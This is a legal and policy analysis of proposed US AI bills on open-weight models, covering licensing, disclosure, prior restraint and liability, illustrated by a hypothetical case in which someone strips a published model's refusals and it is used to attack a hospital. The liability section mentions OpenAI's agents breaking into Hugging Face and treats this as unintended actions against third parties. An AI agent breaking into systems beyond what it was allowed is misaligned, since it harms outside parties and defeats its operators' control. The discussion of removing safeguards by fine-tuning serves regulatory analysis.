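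An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of covered models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers who did not comply could not deploy their models, and deployment expressly includes open-source release. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. A company that runs a closed model could end the violation by switching the model off. For open weights, a court would have to decide whether the violation ended when the publisher took down the page or continued for as long as other people had copies.

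A bipartisan bill from July 2026, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Acting after release has the same problem here, because A could delete its own page and shut down any service it ran, but D's copy would keep working.

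Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published on October 16. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The government would first have to convince a court that the catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

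### Would the SAFE AI Act end open releases?

The SAFE AI Act provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe do not ban open weights, though some critics say the act would end open releases of capable models. The provisions allow the government to block a model because it is dangerous, regardless of how its developer plans to distribute it. The sponsors' November summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes no ban on open weights. It describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

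The safety standards could still have that effect, depending on what the government required. If a model only had to refuse dangerous requests as released, many open-weight models could pass. If it also had to stay safe after an attacker fine-tuned it, the publisher would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, which is harder to achieve for hacking than for biology. If the developer had to be able to monitor or stop the model after release, no open-weight model could pass.

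The critics are therefore wrong to call the draft a ban, but they have reason to worry about how a regulator would use it. Congress could reduce that worry by barring any standard that requires control of a model after release. The regulator would then have to decide whether a model was safe enough to publish without such control. It could still reject A's model, because A's own tests would show what the model could do with its refusals removed.

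### What publishers would have to disclose

The original FRONTIER Act is more specific about disclosure than the other federal bills. It would require large developers to publish a framework covering how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their weights, respond to incidents and decide whether to deploy a model (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). SB 53 already requires something similar. The main difference is that, under the FRONTIER Act, a federal regulator would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks and would license the organisations that check them.

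The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, whose definitions differ from those in the state laws in ways that matter for open weights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. Suppose 30 gangs each use the same published model to attack a hospital, and each attack seriously injures two people. No single attack comes close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people, but together they injure 60. Open weights could realistically do harm through many small attacks by unconnected people, so the draft's definition suits them better.

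Under the draft, an incident can be reportable even if no one has been hurt. But the draft applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train and publish an enormous model without having any obligations under it.

The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. Its sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe duties that fall on developers, so an operator like D would benefit from any warning that became public but would not have to act on it.

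### The free-speech objection to licensing

In the United States, requiring approval before publication is constitutionally riskier than punishing someone afterwards. American courts call a legal ban on speech before it happens a *prior restraint* and rarely allow one. If publishing weights is speech, the MONITOR Act would require a government licence for that speech.

This problem arose with computer code in the 1990s, when US export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and no final ruling followed.

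Supporters of licensing can reply that the government would be controlling what a model does, and that nobody publishes weights to express an idea. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. This argument is stronger for weights, which no person writes, than for either program. A publisher could still describe its model, criticise the regulator and publish its research.

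The reply seems good enough to save a carefully written law, though nobody can be sure how the Supreme Court would treat weights. The law's procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film, and prove that the film was unprotected. It has also struck down licensing systems that did not give officials clear standards. The administration's unpublished criteria would therefore be hard to defend if a publisher could show that its participation was not really voluntary.

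Safety advocates dislike the requirement in Anthropic's draft that the government convince a court, but that is also the part most likely to survive a constitutional challenge. A compromise could keep the court hearing without requiring the government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. It could also let the government block a release for a short period while the court decides.

Liability after publication avoids most of the prior-restraint problem, because A could publish without permission and would answer for the consequences later. A could still argue that the First Amendment limits what F can claim.

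### Making publishers answer for modified versions

F's product claim is weak under current American law partly because B altered the model. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill from July 2026, would remove most of the defence that this alteration provides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote the bill as a template for state legislatures.

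The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could escape liability only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. A change doesn't count as a substantial alteration if the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" it. People in the field know that publishing weights lets others remove refusals, so this defense would hardly ever protect a publisher from someone like B. It might protect a publisher if someone had retrained the model to do something nobody could have expected.

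Under the "should have known" standard, a publisher would also gain little by not testing. If a model's weights "are or may be released", courts deciding whether it was defective would consider whether the developer had tested it with its safeguards removed. Developers would have to keep their test results for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

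Several provisions would be especially hard on open weights:

- A court would consider whether safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and refusals generally are not.
- It would also consider whether the developer monitored the model after deployment and could update or withdraw it.
- The law would apply to any harm that happened at least 90 days after it passed, even if the developer had released the model years earlier. A company could withdraw an old closed model in those 90 days, but an open-weight publisher could not.

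A court would weigh these factors, so failing one would not automatically make a model defective. But two of them would initially count against even a publisher that had done everything possible before release.

The bill also covers many more publishers than its title suggests. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death or serious injury if it operated without meaningful human control. Anyone who develops such a model counts as a frontier developer, whatever it cost to train. Unlike the European directive, the bill has no exemption for non-commercial releases, so a university laboratory could be as liable as Meta.

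The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, takes a more moderate approach. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. A company that deploys someone else's model could be treated as its developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the model. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept lawsuits. F would then avoid the months it takes to deliver court papers to Beijing, but would still have difficulty collecting any money there.

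Congress returned to liability in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If injured people could rely on that duty, F would no longer have to persuade a judge that A owed one. On September 30, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

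The SAFE AI Act also has a liability rule, but it probably would not help F. The rule would make developers liable for *unintended* actions that their models take against third parties, such as those OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face. In F's case the model did what its user intended, so A could argue that the rule does not apply.

### Safe harbours for open weights

Other proposals would reward companies for publishing weights. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published on October 23, 2026, proposes granting it to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes that developers will then rely less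 on Chinese models.

This safe harbour would protect laboratories only from antitrust claims, so F could still sue A. F would benefit from the evaluation instead. If the evaluators had to test a version without refusals, they would probably have found what A found, and A could not have quietly published the model anyway. If they tested only the version that A planned to release, they might have missed it. A laboratory that had promised regular releases would also be under pressure to choose the easier test.

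R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, has proposed tiered shields from liability. How such a shield would affect someone like F depends on what a publisher must do to qualify for it. If A had to test its model without refusals and publish the results, it would have lost the shield by omitting its finding. If A only had to post a model card, it might have kept the shield despite omitting the finding, and F would be worse off than under current law.

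### The proposals compared

The table shows each proposal's position in early December 2026. A dash means that the sponsors' summaries and news reports describe no such rule.

| Proposal and status | Does release need approval? | What must the developer disclose? | Does it answer for modified versions? | What do hosts and operators owe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, introduced December 3, 2026 | Yes | Enough for an independent evaluation | — | — |
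| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft of December 2, 2026 | It must meet federal standards, and the government can block it | Safety framework and incident reports | Only a rule on models' unintended actions | — |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 23, 2026 and since revised | No, but the government can block it | Framework, model card and incident reports (July version) | — | — |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced September 2025 | It must comply with federal testing | Information for the testing programme | — | — |
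| AI LEAD Act, introduced September 2025 | No | Adequate warnings | Someone who substantially modifies a model can be liable as its developer | Operators can be liable if they substantially modify or misuse a model |
| Future of Life Institute bill, a template from July 2026 | No | Warnings and documentation for those who use or pass on the model | Yes, if the change was foreseeable | They can share liability for the whole harm |
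| Manhattan Institute plan of October 2026 | Only for laboratories that accept the trade | Enough for an independent evaluation | No change | No change |

### The example case under two proposals

The MONITOR Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill differ most in how they would treat the example case. Suppose A is an American company and its model is advanced enough for both bills to cover it.

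Under the MONITOR Act, A would need approval before publishing. An evaluator with access to A's records would probably see the hospital finding. The regulator could then refuse approval, or perhaps require A to warn hospitals first, and either step might have prevented F's injury. If the regulator approved the release anyway, F would have only the claims that exist today.

B's position under a licensing law is less clear. If every modified version needed its own approval, thousands of harmless modifiers would have to apply, and someone like B could post the model anonymously instead. If modified versions were exempt, the regulator judging A's model would have to assume that somebody would remove its refusals. Exempting them seems much more practical. B could then release the altered version, and C and D could offer it, without permission.

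Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, A could publish without asking permission. After the attack, F could sue A as the manufacturer, and A could not use B's modification as a defense because A had tested the same change. A's silence would count as a failure to warn. B would probably be a manufacturer too, since the bill's definition includes any frontier developer that contributed to a model's fine-tuning or release.

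D would be liable together with A if D's decision to sell unscreened access was a proximate cause of the attack. F could then collect the whole $10 million from the earlier example from either company. A court dividing the cost between them would consider what each knew about the model's risks, which favours D, because A kept the finding to itself. A could not use its licence to shift its costs to D, because the institute's bill would cancel any clause that made others cover a frontier developer's costs.

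C would count as a distributor if it hosted the model in the course of business. But Section 230 would probably still protect C, because a state law cannot override a federal one. Congress would have to change Section 230 before a state could make hosts share liability.

F could still lose. The bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects and causation, so A could still argue that E would have attacked the hospital with another model.

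A state could adopt the institute's bill even if Congress passed the MONITOR Act, which would not override stricter state laws. A might then get federal approval for its release and still have to pay F, because under the institute's bill compliance with regulations does not by itself defeat a claim. A would consider that unfair if it had shown the regulator everything, but its complaint would be much weaker if it had omitted the hospital finding from its application.
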